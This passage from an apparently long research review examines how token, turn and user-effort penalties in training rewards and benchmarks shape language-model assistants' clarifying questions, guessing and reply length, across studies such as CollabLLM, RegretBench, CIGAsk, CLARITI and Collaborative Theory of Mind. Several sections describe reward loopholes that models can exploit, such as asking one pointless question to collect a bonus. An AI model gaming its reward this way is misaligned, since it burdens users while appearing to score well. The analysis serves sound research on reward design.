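Chen and colleagues say that this rewards the model for answering clear requests directly. But their formula seems to give the bonus only if the model asks at least one question. A correct answer with no question would earn the base score, and a correct answer after one very helpful question would earn twice as much. The reward would then encourage the first question and penalize later ones, which may be why the model asks questions about so many clear requests.

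Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the reward and retrained the model on math problems. With the full reward, it solved 32.7% of the problems in an average of 1.80 turns. Without the bonus, so that only correct answers counted, it solved 27.5% in 2.04 turns. When the bonus depended only on helpfulness, the average rose to 2.63 turns, the highest of any version. When it depended only on efficiency, the model used the fewest turns but solved 25.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model committing itself before its reasoning was complete.

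In the last result, the model guesses prematurely, as one would expect under a turn penalty, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of such a penalty. With the helpfulness rating removed, a single pointless question earns the full bonus, so the model had a reason to ask one question of any quality and then stop. The drop in accuracy may therefore come from worse questions as well as fewer of them.

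Training also reduced the model's average output on the math task from 3,610 tokens to 1,700. A version trained without a user to consult averaged 1,670, so neither a charge on tokens nor an exchange with the user was necessary for the reduction. Chen and colleagues describe it as reduced reasoning computation, but their counts don't separate the reasoning from the answer that follows it. The visible answer could have stayed the same length while the hidden reasoning got shorter.

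The Llama model behind CollabLLM has no separate reasoning phase, so the tokens it saves are ones that a user would have seen. CollabLLM is therefore more relevant to skeleton answers than any experiment that shortens hidden reasoning. Shortening hidden reasoning can still shift work to the user, but it would do so through mistakes that the user has to find and repair, even if the answer looks complete.

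Chen and colleagues also compared their model with the untrained one in conversations with eight members of their own research group. The problems were school math questions with a necessary fact removed. The trained model needed 1.22 turns instead of 2.63, generated 1,150 tokens instead of 3,670, and was right 59% of the time instead of 31%. The participants preferred the trained model in 52% of comparisons, the untrained model in 20%, and neither in the rest. Assistant output and user labor fell together, as they can when the original model wastes both. But since every problem lacked a fact, this test couldn't measure how often the model would ask needless questions of people who had already given enough information.

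### A benchmark with an uncharged user

Developers use scores to choose between models and prompts, so a reward can affect how an assistant behaves even if no model is trained on it. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces RegretBench, a test in which an assistant gets an ambiguous request from a simulated user who has one particular meaning in mind. The assistant can ask up to five questions before it must answer. It earns 1 for settling on the right meaning and 0 otherwise, minus a charge for assistant tokens and further penalties for poor questions. Its regret is the gap between its score and that of a reference strategy that plans over the possible meanings.

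Ta and colleagues state that the simulated user's tokens aren't charged. The assistant is therefore charged the same for a question that draws a three-word reply as for an equally long one that makes the user write a paragraph. It is also penalized for asking a question that can't separate the possible meanings, that the user can't answer, or that is unnecessary because the meaning is already clear. These penalties indirectly account for some of the user's labor, but not for the effort of answering a good question.

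Even this incomplete scoring separates models with similar success rates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout both identify the right meaning about 79% of the time, but GPT-4.1 asks an average of 1.2 questions and Scout 2.1. GPT-4.1 scores 0.66 and Scout 0.44. About half of that gap comes from assistant tokens and half from the penalties for poor questions. GPT-4.1 uses fewer tokens and also interrupts the user less, so in this comparison charging for tokens favors the model that is better for the user.

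The charge can also cover text the user never sees. K2-Think V2, a reasoning model, scores −4.24 despite a success rate of 74%. It asks roughly three times as many questions as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its token charge is 33 times as high. Long reasoning probably explains the gap, although Ta and colleagues define the count only as "assistant-side tokens" and don't say whether it includes hidden ones. If it does, a low score may reflect long hidden reasoning more than a tiresome conversation.

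RegretBench's closest equivalent to a brevity instruction is a prompt with one example dialogue, in which the assistant asks a single concrete question and then answers. The prompt also warns against repeating questions and listing every possible meaning. With this prompt, the average number of questions from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 1.07 to 0.95, and its token charge fell by a tenth. Its success rate fell from 71.1% to 69.3%, but its overall score rose slightly, from 0.566 to 0.571. The lower token charge offset the extra failures only in combination with fewer penalties.

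The benchmark score improved even though the assistant settled on the wrong meaning for roughly two more users in a hundred. Each failure deducts one point, but scoring ends with the assistant's answer, so the time a user would spend discovering the mistake and starting again isn't counted separately. The increase in failures is small enough that it could be noise, but a developer who picked prompts by this score would choose the one that leaves more people to sort out a misunderstanding. A different prompt, which explained when to ask and when to answer, avoided this trade-off by reducing the token charge and raising success to 71.5%.

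### The missing comparison

Neither the training experiments nor the benchmark checked finished answers for skipped steps, placeholder comments or instructions that hand part of the job back to the user. The task scores would catch a program that doesn't run, but would be less likely to catch a document that still needs assembly or a correct answer with the explanation cut out. These works therefore leave the theory's prediction of skeleton answers untested. They did find needless questions, though the cause is uncertain.

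Testing the cause would require training the same model at least three times, with the same tasks and simulated user. The first run would have no token penalty, the second would add one, and the third would also charge for the user's reading, replies, repair and leftover work. All three runs would have to omit the interactivity bonus, since the assistant might otherwise ask questions just because the judge rewards them. Repeating the second run at several values of λ would also help show where the penalty starts to remove content as well as padding.

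People would then need to use the three assistants to finish the same job to the same standard, stopping whenever they liked. An assistant that wrote half a program would no longer look efficient, because the measured time would include the user writing the other half. If the token penalty shortened replies but lengthened the time to finish the job, and adding a charge for user labor brought that time back down, the penalty would be the cause of the extra time. If the penalty alone shortened both replies and total time, the assistant would mostly have been cutting unneeded words at that value of λ.

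## Experiments that charge for the user's turns or effort

In the spreadsheet example, a penalty on the user's replies made guessing better than asking, even though the guess was wrong 40% of the time. This effect is hard to test because language models often guess early even without a penalty. The idea of penalizing turns predates these models and comes from spoken dialogue systems, which had to decide how much to ask a caller.

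### Asking for a date

*A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert, 2000) treats designing a dialog system as an optimization problem. The designer describes the possible states of a conversation and the available actions, sets the costs, and has an algorithm find the strategy with the lowest cost. The cost function assigns separate costs to interactions with the user, errors in the information collected, and items left unfilled.

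Their example is a system that needs a day and a month from the user. It can ask for both in one question, ask for each separately, or close the conversation without asking. Suppose speech recognition gets each item wrong 20% of the time after a combined question and 5% after separate ones. Let the penalty be 10 for each error, 5 for each unfilled item and I for each question. The table leaves out any penalty common to all three strategies.

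| Strategy | Expected cost | I = 2 | I = 4 | I = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask twice | 2I + 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Ask once | I + 4 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Close without asking | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Asking twice gives the lowest total penalty when the penalty per question is below 3, asking once when it is between 3 and 6, and closing without asking when it is above 6. The best choice also depends on the penalty for an unfilled item. If that drops from 5 to 1, closing without asking adds a penalty of only 2, so the system should ask twice when the penalty per question is below 0.5 and otherwise not ask. Asking once is then never best, because its expected errors alone add 4.

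A high charge per turn therefore has the predicted effect in this model. When the dialogue system stops early, it leaves a visible blank, but a language model usually fills the blank with something plausible, so not asking leads to an error that the user may not notice.

Later dialogue researchers commonly used a simpler reward, with a fixed penalty for each turn and a bonus for completing the task. They often chose these amounts by hand.

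### Guessing when turns are free

A turn penalty can cause early guesses only if the assistant would have asked questions without it. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4 responds to requests that leave out important facts. Some requests were real messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For others, the researchers gave an imaginary user up to four requirements for a movie, a gift or a plant, and wrote a request that revealed only some of them. A language model then classified GPT-4's first reply as, for example, a direct answer, a hedge covering several cases, or a few clarifying questions.

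GPT-4 asked questions more often as requests became vaguer, but direct answers remained by far its most common reply. Vague requests were also common in practice, with the classifier labeling more than 23% of 600 sampled OpenAssistant messages as lacking something critical.

In another test, on movie recommendations, GPT-4 could recommend immediately or ask first. Its recommendations met more of the user's requirements when it asked first, especially if the original request had revealed at most one of them. For these very vague requests, direct answers were also longer on average than any other type of reply, because GPT-4 added explanations and long lists. A turn penalty should encourage early guesses and long replies that make the answer hard to find, but GPT-4 produced both by default.

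Herlihy and colleagues suspect the cause is that training usually scores each reply on its own, which Wu and colleagues also point to. They didn't train a model to check this. If they are right, GPT-4's training rewarded questions too little, which can have the same effect as charging for them. When prompted to ask about important missing facts, GPT-4 did so much more often, but it tended to ask more than three questions at once when requests were very vague.

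OpenAI hasn't published the full details of GPT-4's training, so it may have included a turn penalty. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on about 1,300 example conversations with clarifying questions. This stage only taught the models to imitate the examples and had no turn penalty. Afterward, neither model asked any questions on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables, even when the user hadn't said which year they meant. Early guessing is therefore weak evidence of a turn penalty unless the same assistant asks more when the penalty is removed.

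### Charging by effort

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replace the flat penalty with one that depends on how hard a question is to answer. They trained Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on two tasks: finding which functions in a program must change to fix a reported bug, and answering difficult research questions by searching documents. For the first task, they shortened the bug reports from an average of 194 words to 11. The simulated user had the full version and could answer questions from it.

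A question is low-effort if the full version contains the answer, medium-effort if the user has to think before saying they don't know, and high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or code. The agent earns a bonus of 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort. It loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The reward also includes a task score from 0 to 1 and a term for following the user's preferences, which range from wanting one question at a time to wanting none.

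This scheme gives the agent 0.05 whether it asks one low-effort question or ten, so in principle nothing discourages the other nine. It also classes a question as low-effort based on where the information is, not how long the answer takes to write. A simulated user can copy a stack trace from the full report, but a real person who typed 11 words might have to reproduce the bug to get one.

The training formula has a second loophole. It limits each attempt's total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with other attempts. An agent that fails the task completely therefore loses almost no reward by asking high-effort questions, because its reward is already close to the minimum.

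Training on the bug task raised the agent's average only from about 0.5 questions per session to 1.2, and most of the extra questions were low-effort. By the end, the agent asked questions in every session with a vague report, up from half, but still in relatively few sessions with a precise one. This may be because further questions gain nothing once the agent knows what it needs. Another possible reason is that some simulated users deduct a full point for any question, or for asking in more than one turn, which partly closes the first loophole. Sun and colleagues also trained a version that ignored user preferences, where the loophole would have been wider, but they report its scores and not how many questions it asked.

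In a separate experiment, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions without penalties or the bonus, and Sun and colleagues counted 2.39 of them as good. The penalties reduced the average to 0.81 questions, of which 0.72 were good. Adding the bonus raised these numbers to 1.10 and 1.02.

The penalties removed nearly all the bad questions, but also more than two-thirds of the good ones, which were not penalized. Some of those good questions may have been unnecessary. The agent also can't be sure beforehand what a user will be able to answer, so a penalty on bad questions can partly act as a penalty on all questions.

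If this had made the agent guess too early, its task score should have fallen. The results for the bug task show no such drop:

| Agent | Task score (0–100) | Sessions that stayed low-effort (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 |
| Trained on task score alone | 56.8 | 42.5 |
| Trained without the effort charge | 53.4 | 37.8 |
| Trained with the full reward | 56.3 | 75.6 |

The last column also counts a session as high-effort if the agent answers a vague report wrongly without asking anything, since the user then has to find and fix the mistake. Measures of user effort rarely include repair. As Sun and colleagues describe it, the training reward penalizes only questions, so an agent that guesses wrong without asking loses nothing beyond the task score.

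The effort charge seems to have worked because it was small compared with what a question was worth. An agent trained on the vague reports without being able to ask questions scored 44.1. The agent with the full reward scored about 12 points more, or 0.12 on the scale of the reward. A medium-effort question reduced the reward by 0.1, and most questions carried no charge. A flat charge well above 0.12 per question might have made it better never to ask, but Sun and colleagues only switched the charges on and off and didn't vary their size.

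They also had 33 people with programming experience use three agents to fix bugs in 300 sessions. The trained agent asked at least one question in 98% of sessions, compared with about 35% for both the original model and OpenAI's GPT-5. Participants said the number of questions was about right in 79% of the trained agent's sessions, and more often complained that the other two asked too few. The trained agent's overall rating was 3.75, above the original model's 3.45 and close to GPT-5's 3.79. However, it fixed 71% of the bugs, compared with 85% for GPT-5.

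However, the trained agent also asked these participants more high-effort questions than the other agents did, despite the heavy penalty in training. Some participants complained that questions were generic or repeated, and that an agent kept asking for details they couldn't provide. The participants could see the full bug description and the correct fix, so they probably found the questions easier to answer than someone with a real bug would.

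### Rewarding useful questions

CIGAsk, a method by Li and colleagues, rewards helpful questions instead of penalizing turns. After each question, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The reward is 0.3 times the natural logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is about 0.21 if the reply doubles the probability, zero if the probability stays the same, and negative if it falls. The reward for one question can't go above 0.60 or below −0.15.

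This reward can't teach a model to ask questions if it never asks any, so CIGAsk adds another, which depends on whether the request is labeled ambiguous in the data. For an ambiguous request, the assistant gains 0.30 if it asks and loses 0.30 if it doesn't. For a clear request, it loses 0.30 if it asks and gets nothing extra if it answers directly. As with Sun and colleagues' bonus, only the first question affects the added reward. Li and colleagues allow up to three questions, and the second and third add no penalty.

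They tested the 7-billion-parameter model on PACIFIC with each part of the reward removed. Answer quality is the word overlap between the assistant's answer and the correct one.

| Reward | Answer quality (0–100) | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIGAsk | 79.5 | 87 | 26 |
| No reward for informative replies | 74.4 | 76 | 17 |
| No reward based on ambiguity | 73.6 | 17 | 4 |
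| Answer quality only | 68.3 | 9 | 4 |

The last row is further evidence that models guess early even without a turn penalty. Asking itself carried no penalty and would have improved the answers, but a model trained with reinforcement learning on answer quality alone asked clarifying questions on only 9% of ambiguous requests. A 0.30 deduction for badly formatted questions may have discouraged asking somewhat.

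It is less clear whether the full reward would save users time. About 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so in every 100 requests the assistant would ask 14 useful questions and 22 needless ones. With the timings from the spreadsheet example, the useful questions would save about 690 seconds and the needless ones would waste about 790. The rate of needless questions is close to CollabLLM's 28% on a different test.

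Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same reward, behaved very differently. It asked clarifying questions on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones. At those rates, the questions would save far more time than they waste. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference between the models could be luck, but it suggests that a penalty tuned on one model may not suit another.

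The quality of the simulated user also affects how often the assistant asks for clarification. Li and colleagues mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the simulated user. When they replaced it with a 3-billion-parameter model, the assistant asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests. The smaller model's reply matched what the user meant in only one of eight cases checked. Training with a user who gives bad answers can make guessing seem sensible, so an assistant may guess prematurely even without a turn penalty.

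Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to ask all its questions before a coding agent starts work. They tested it on 250 software issues with some information removed. GPT-5 simulated the user and answered the questions from the full issue.

| Who asks | Issues resolved (%) | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
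| Nobody | 22.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent sees the full issue | 41.6 | 0 |

CLARITI effectively tied with GPT-5, resolving three more issues, and asked 41% fewer questions. Both models send all their questions at once, so the user needs to reply only once in either case. The user saves reading and writing rather than turns, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the result as roughly half the user interactions.

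CLARITI's reward includes no penalty per question. It averages four ratings of the whole set of questions: whether they avoid asking for what the issue already states, whether they avoid repetition and stock phrasing, whether the full issue contains the answers, and how much the missing information tends to affect success. An extra question lowers the reward only if it lowers this average, so six questions can score as high as three.

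Before reinforcement learning, CLARITI asked 1.5 questions per issue and the agent resolved 24.2% of issues. Training doubled the number of questions, and the success rate rose by half, so it is doubtful that the reward saved users effort by discouraging questions. CLARITI asks fewer questions than GPT-5 mainly because it started much lower.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of the user's labor. In one example, GPT-5 Nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, asked one question covering build commands, configuration files and custom scripts. CLARITI asked three questions about the same issue, requesting screenshots, a small reproducible example and software versions. Making the screenshots and the example could take a user much longer than answering several simple questions. Only about 37% of the questions from either CLARITI or GPT-5 were for missing information that the full issue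 contained, so a user would face roughly two unhelpful questions from CLARITI and three from GPT-5.

Conversations can also get shorter without a turn penalty. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded an assistant for the format and quality of its clarifying questions in simulated booking conversations. The reward didn't penalize asking or give credit for completing the booking. Even so, the average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, while the success rate rose from 26% to 46%. Asking about the right thing early seems to have prevented longer confusion later. Acikgoz and colleagues warn that, in other settings, an assistant trained without a penalty for asking could ask long or repetitive questions.

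### Changing the price of a turn

As with the token penalty, an experiment can show that a turn penalty causes guessing only if it changes that penalty alone and counts wrong answers as well as questions. Levin and colleagues' model allows this, but it is a calculation about a system with known error rates. Neither CLARITI nor SpeakRL has a turn penalty to change. Sun and colleagues come closer. Switching on their penalties cut the number of questions by more than 80%, but they report no task scores for that comparison. They also penalized only questions that were hard to answer, so a flat penalty could have a quite different effect.

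Li and colleagues tried three sizes for their ambiguity reward. At 0.1, the assistant asked about 68% of ambiguous requests and 18% of clear ones. At 0.3, it asked about 87% and 26%, and at 0.5, about 79% and 19%. These results don't isolate the effect of charging for turns, because a larger reward also increases the penalty for failing to ask about an ambiguous request. They used a fixed charge of 0.03 per turn when preparing the model for one other dataset, but report no comparison without it.

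*Value of Information* directly varies the penalty for asking a question, but only in the rule the agent uses to decide when to ask, not in training. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the method matched or beat hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty. The rule is designed to make the agent more likely to stop asking when the penalty is higher, so the results don't show what an assistant would learn from a penalty in training. Another group tested this more directly by training an assistant on a range of question penalties, although its reward also penalizes the assistant's words.

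The rule itself has a weakness because it accounts for only the next question. In one of the games, the agent must identify one of 100 animals using yes-or-no questions, and a correct guess is worth 1 point. If all the animals seem equally likely, the best first question cuts the list to 50, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2%, so the question is worth 0.01 points on its own. If each question deducts 0.05 points, an agent following the rule guesses immediately, with a 99% chance of being wrong. But seven well-chosen questions would identify any of the 100 animals and deduct only 0.35 points. An agent can guess too early even when the deduction correctly reflects the value of the user's time, because it values each question separately when several are useful only in combination.

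## Experiments that charge both sides

Penalizing both an assistant's questions and its words should leave less room to shift the burden than penalizing only one, but the outcome depends on the relative weight of the two penalties and on any burdens that neither penalty covers.

In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one assistant under many combinations of the two penalties. This is the most direct test so far of whether an assistant changes the kind of reply it gives when the relative sizes of the penalties change.

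### A price for questions and a price for words

Their reward for a conversation is

F − αn − βw

F measures, from 0 to 100, how much the user's final answer overlaps in wording with the correct one. n is the number of clarifying questions, which is at most one, and w is the number of words in the assistant's final reply. In training, the penalty α was 0, 2 or 20 points per question, and the penalty β was 0.1, 0.7 or 5 points per word. The assistant's instructions state both penalties, so a single model can learn to behave differently under each combination.

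Google's Gemma 2 9B plays the assistant, and a second copy of the model plays a user who asks a question with one meaning in mind. The assistant can guess the meaning, ask the user for it, or give a multi-answer, from which the user picks out the relevant part. The questions come from AmbigQA, which covers general knowledge, and PACIFIC, the set about financial tables that Li and colleagues also used. An AmbigQA question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, for example, could refer to the men's team or the women's.

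Suppose a one-word guess scores 50 on average, and that asking first, or covering both meanings in ten words, raises the score to 65. The rewards are then:

| Price per question | Price per word | Guess | Ask first | Both meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 58 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 49.9 | 44.9 | 64 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 40 | 15 |

Asking has the highest reward when the penalty for questions is low and the penalty for words is high. Giving multiple answers is best when the question penalty is high and the word penalty is low. Guessing has the highest reward when both penalties are high.

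The trained assistant asked fewer questions when the charge per question rose, and gave fewer multi-answers when the charge per word rose. On AmbigQA, it asked a question in 54.8% of conversations when questions were free, 42.7% when the charge was 2 points and 18.3% when it was 20. It gave multi-answers in 28.9% of conversations at 0.1 points per word, 14.6% at 0.7 and 9.5% at 5. The same pattern appeared on PACIFIC and with a smaller Gemma model and a Qwen model, though the Qwen model rarely asked questions at any charge.

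Each of these percentages averages over the other price, so they don't show whether a higher price for questions led the assistant to give more multi-answers. Berant and colleagues tested this more directly by holding the price of a question at 20 and varying the price of a word, including values the assistant hadn't seen in training. Multi-answers became more common as the price of a word fell. With the price of a word held at 5, the assistant asked questions less often as their price rose. Both results fit the table, but neither shows how many of the avoided questions were replaced by multi-answers and how many by guesses.

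Averages can also move in the right direction while many individual choices are wrong. The researchers simulated the alternatives for each user's question to find the best action at each penalty. When raising the penalty for a clarifying question from 0 to 20 should have changed whether the assistant asked one, it made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC. When raising the penalty per word from 0.1 to 5 should have changed whether it gave a multi-answer, it made the right change only 9% and 14% of the time. Berant and colleagues think this is because the original model wrote better clarifying questions than multi-answers, so it had better examples of questions to learn from in training.

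The prices cover a wide range of exchange rates between questions and words. At 20 points per question and 0.1 per word, a question counts as much as 200 words. At 2 points per question and 5 per word, it counts as less than half a word. In the spreadsheet example, a question took 36 seconds of the user's time, as long as reading about 135 words. Of the nine price combinations used in training, only 20 and 0.1 counts a question as that many words or more. The next highest counts it as about 29 words, which is too low for the spreadsheet example by a factor of almost five. Someone driving might still prefer a question to a long spoken list, so no single exchange rate is right for everyone. Berant and colleagues leave open how a developer would find the right prices for a particular user.

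### Learning to follow the prices

Stating the prices in a prompt did not reliably make models account for them. Before training, Gemma asked more questions on AmbigQA as the price of asking rose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did too, asking in 24% of conversations when questions were free and 50% when they cost 20 points. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often as the price rose, going from 34% of conversations to 22%, but it gave multi-answers in at least 58% of conversations at every word price. Its answers to ambiguous questions were more accurate than the trained Gemma's, with an overlap score of 30.6 compared with 19.9, but its average reward was lower, at −19.9 compared with 6.6.

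Berant and colleagues conclude that the original Gemma model can't reason about numerical costs. Even a version that had to estimate the reward for each action before choosing one didn't respond to the costs. But responding to the cost of a question also requires knowing how much the question would help. The worked examples in that version's prompt assume that guessing between two meanings scores 50 and asking first scores 100. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, Gemma scored 14.3 when it always answered directly and 16.3 when it always asked first, probably because it often didn't know the answer under any meaning. A model that relied on the examples would accept a 20-point penalty for a question that gains 2 points. This mismatch doesn't explain why that version also ignored the cost of words.

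The training method, Reinforced Self-Training, gives the model evidence of each action's value. For each meaning of each question, the researchers ran 192 simulated conversations at randomly chosen prices. They discarded failed conversations and grouped the rest by sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering. For each pair of prices, they found the sequence with the highest average reward across all meanings of the question. They then trained the assistant to imitate the best conversations that used this sequence, and repeated the process twice with the updated model.

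Averaging across meanings keeps the assistant from learning to copy lucky guesses. If the user means the men's team, an immediate answer about that team earns full marks and avoids the penalty for asking a question. The same answer fails if the user means the women's team, and the average includes both outcomes. After one round of training, the average reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 2.0 with this method and −11.5 without it. On PACIFIC the difference was only about one point.

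The procedure probably also makes guessing look better than it is. Before averaging rewards, the researchers discard conversations whose final answer has almost no overlap with the correct one, so a completely wrong guess never lowers the average reward for guessing. In the first round on AmbigQA, this filter removed 66% of conversations.

On ambiguous questions, the results averaged over all prices were:

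| Assistant | AmbigQA reward | AmbigQA overlap | PACIFIC reward | PACIFIC overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with the prices | −34.5 | 16.2 | 11.5 | 55.3 |
| Prompted to estimate rewards first | −20.1 | 16.4 | 33.0 | 50.0 |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 14.3 | 42.4 | 52.3 |
| Always asks first | −9.6 | 16.3 | 45.5 | 62.7 |
| Trained on both prices | 6.6 | 19.9 | 54.3 | 65.7 |

The trained assistant had the highest reward and the most accurate answers on both sets. Some of the improvement came from better-formatted answers rather than better decisions, since training Gemma only on direct answers raised its AmbigQA overlap score from 14.3 to 16.4.

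The trained assistant also asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions in AmbigQA and 21% of those in PACIFIC. CollabLLM and CIGAsk asked needless questions at similar rates. However, asking carried no penalty in a third of these conversations. Even a policy that chose the best actions in hindsight asked for clarification on 20% and 16% of the clear questions, so most of the needless questions result from the missing penalty rather than a failure to learn.

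One variant shows that a joint reward can rise while answers get worse. It learned which action to take, but not how to word its questions and answers. After one round, its joint reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was 4.5, compared with 2.0 for the full method, although its overlap score was only 6.8, compared with 17.3. The two penalties took about 2 points from the variant's score and 15 from the full method's. When an assistant is rarely right, saying less can raise the reward more than answering better does. On clear questions, where the model had more reward to lose, the same variant scored far lower than the full method.

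### A joint charge worth at most one point

In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) also charge for what the user writes. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on math, coding and writing tasks, with a larger Qwen model as the simulated user. At each turn, the assistant asks a question, shows a draft, or submits the last draft it showed. Before showing a draft, it predicts the user's reply. If that reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft up to three times and shows the user only the last version. Training rewards the assistant for the whole conversation and separately teaches it to predict the simulated user's replies.

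The cost of a conversation is

C = 0.5(n/n₀) + 0.1 min(1, W/W₀) + 0.4 min(1, V/V₀)

Here n is the number of user messages, W is the number of tokens in them, and V is the number of visible assistant tokens. The maximum number of turns is n₀, and tokens beyond the limits W₀ and V₀ add nothing to the charge. The reward is q − 0.01C, where q is the task score from 0 to 1. The effort charge can therefore lower the reward by at most one point on a 100-point scale.

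In the coding task, n₀ is 6, W₀ is 2,000 and V₀ is 600. The formula therefore charges as much for one more user reply as for 125 visible assistant tokens, close to the 123 that gave the right threshold for asking in the spreadsheet example. But it charges only a thirteenth as much for a token the user writes as for one the assistant writes. The user in the spreadsheet example takes five times as long to write a token as to read one, so the formula undercharges for writing, relative to reading, by a factor of more than 60. The charge per reply makes up for some of this, but the formula still charges hardly more for a long reply than for a short one.

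The effort charge can affect training out of proportion to its size. Zeng and colleagues use GRPO (group-relative policy optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that compares four conversations about the same task and strengthens those with above-average rewards. It divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards within the group. In math, where an answer is either right or wrong, all four conversations often have the same task score. Their rewards then differ only by the effort charge, and the division magnifies that difference. If all four fail, training favors the one with the lowest effort charge.

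Zeng and colleagues switched the effort charge and the prediction training on and off separately, which gave four versions of the assistant:

| Task | Prediction training | Effort charge | Task score (0–100) | Visible assistant tokens | User replies | User tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | No | No | 77.2 | 581 | 2.42 | 106 |
| | No | Yes | 77.8 | 290 | 2.28 | 86 |
| | Yes | No | 82.2 | 871 | 2.23 | 93 |
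| | Yes | Yes | 79.6 | 541 | 2.24 | 90 |
| Coding | No | No | 48.1 | 550 | 3.29 | 82 |
| | No | Yes | 47.0 | 571 | 2.78 | 73 |
| | Yes | No | 54.4 | 527 | 2.98 | 78 |
| | Yes | Yes | 51.1 | 460 | 2.57 | 69 |
| Writing | No | No | 18.1 | 1,168 | 4.79 | 105 |
| | No | Yes | 18.0 | 1,198 | 4.69 | 106 |
| | Yes | No | 19.2 | 1,396 | 5.00 | 113 |
| | Yes | Yes | 19.1 | 960 | 3.89 | 87 |

In the versions with prediction training, the effort charge cut user replies by 14% on coding and 22% on writing, and cut visible assistant tokens by 13% and 31%. Both fell, so the assistant wasn't saving its own words by making the user write more. Without prediction training, the charge reduced replies on coding by about 15% but made little difference on writing. An assistant that can anticipate an objection can address it early, which saves a turn without making the answer worse.

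With prediction training, the charge also lowered task scores by 2.5 points on math and 3.4 on coding. This may be chance, because the standard error is nearly 2 points for each math score and about 3 for each coding score. If the drop is real, the version trained without the charge would get a higher reward even when the reward includes the charge, because reducing effort can save at most one point.

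The counts of user replies and tokens cover only conversations in which the user replied at least once, which includes almost all the coding and writing conversations. About two-thirds of math conversations ended with the first answer, so the table leaves out any difference in how often users had to reply at all. Combining the reply counts with the average number of turns gives about 0.78 replies per math conversation for the full method and between 0.66 and 0.73 for the other three versions, so by this estimate the full method didn't save users any replies on math.

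### Early answers under a joint charge

Zeng and colleagues also trained the same model on the same joint reward with an ordinary prompt, without predictions or hidden drafts. For coding and writing, they told the model in the prompt that the user's request was incomplete and that it must ask questions before answering. On writing, the model still answered immediately both before and after training, averaging 1.00 turns per conversation. On coding, training raised the average from 1.65 turns to 2.01, or about one question per task, and the conversation still ended with the first program.

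The untrained model already gave these early answers, so the joint charge didn't cause them, but training with it didn't stop them either. A question adds to the charge, so it can raise the reward only by improving the task score. If all four conversations in a group begin with an immediate answer, GRPO has no opening question to compare them with and can't reinforce asking. Training did improve the answers, raising the coding score from 34.0 to 48.9 and the writing score from 13.7 to 17.9.

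The four versions that could show drafts before submitting them averaged between 3.6 and 6 turns on these tasks, even the one trained without an effort charge or predictions. Under the ordinary prompt, the assistant's final answer ended the conversation, so the user had no chance to react to it. The number of turns therefore depended more on the conversation's format than on the charges in the reward.

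On math, training with the ordinary prompt raised the average number of turns from 1.23 to 2.16 and the visible output from 1,104 to 2,255 tokens, although the reward charged for both. The conversation continues until the assistant answers correctly or runs out of turns, so another attempt can turn a failure into a success. The formula also stops charging for assistant tokens after 1,024, so much of the extra output added no further penalty.

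The assistant trained with the full method also asked few questions. On coding, questions made up 27% of the assistant's actions when it was trained without the charge or predictions, but only 3% when it was trained with both. With both, it usually showed the user a program and let them point out what was wrong. When Zeng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept questions frequent, task scores fell by 7.1 points on math, 2.1 on coding and 0.3 on writing, so more questions wouldn't necessarily have helped, at least with this simulated user.

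A real user might see it differently, because checking a program for a wrong assumption usually takes longer than answering a question about that assumption, and some users can't read code at all. The formula penalizes the program's length and the user's reply, but not the work of finding the mistake. The simulated user has the full specification and can compare the program against it without effort.

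### Planning for corrections

An assistant that shows a draft and waits for a reaction relies on the user to notice errors. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* accounts for this reliance in REVOIR, a planning method that doesn't require training. Before each reply, a language model lists five things the user might mean, weights each one, and proposes several questions. REVOIR then applies the value-of-information rule, using simulated user replies to estimate how much each question would improve the assistant's next answer.

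Answering immediately has an extra benefit if the user can object to a wrong answer, because the objection supplies information. REVOIR estimates the chance of an objection as one minus the weight of the most likely meaning. A weight of 0.6 therefore gives an estimated 40% chance that the user will correct the answer and the assistant will get a second attempt.

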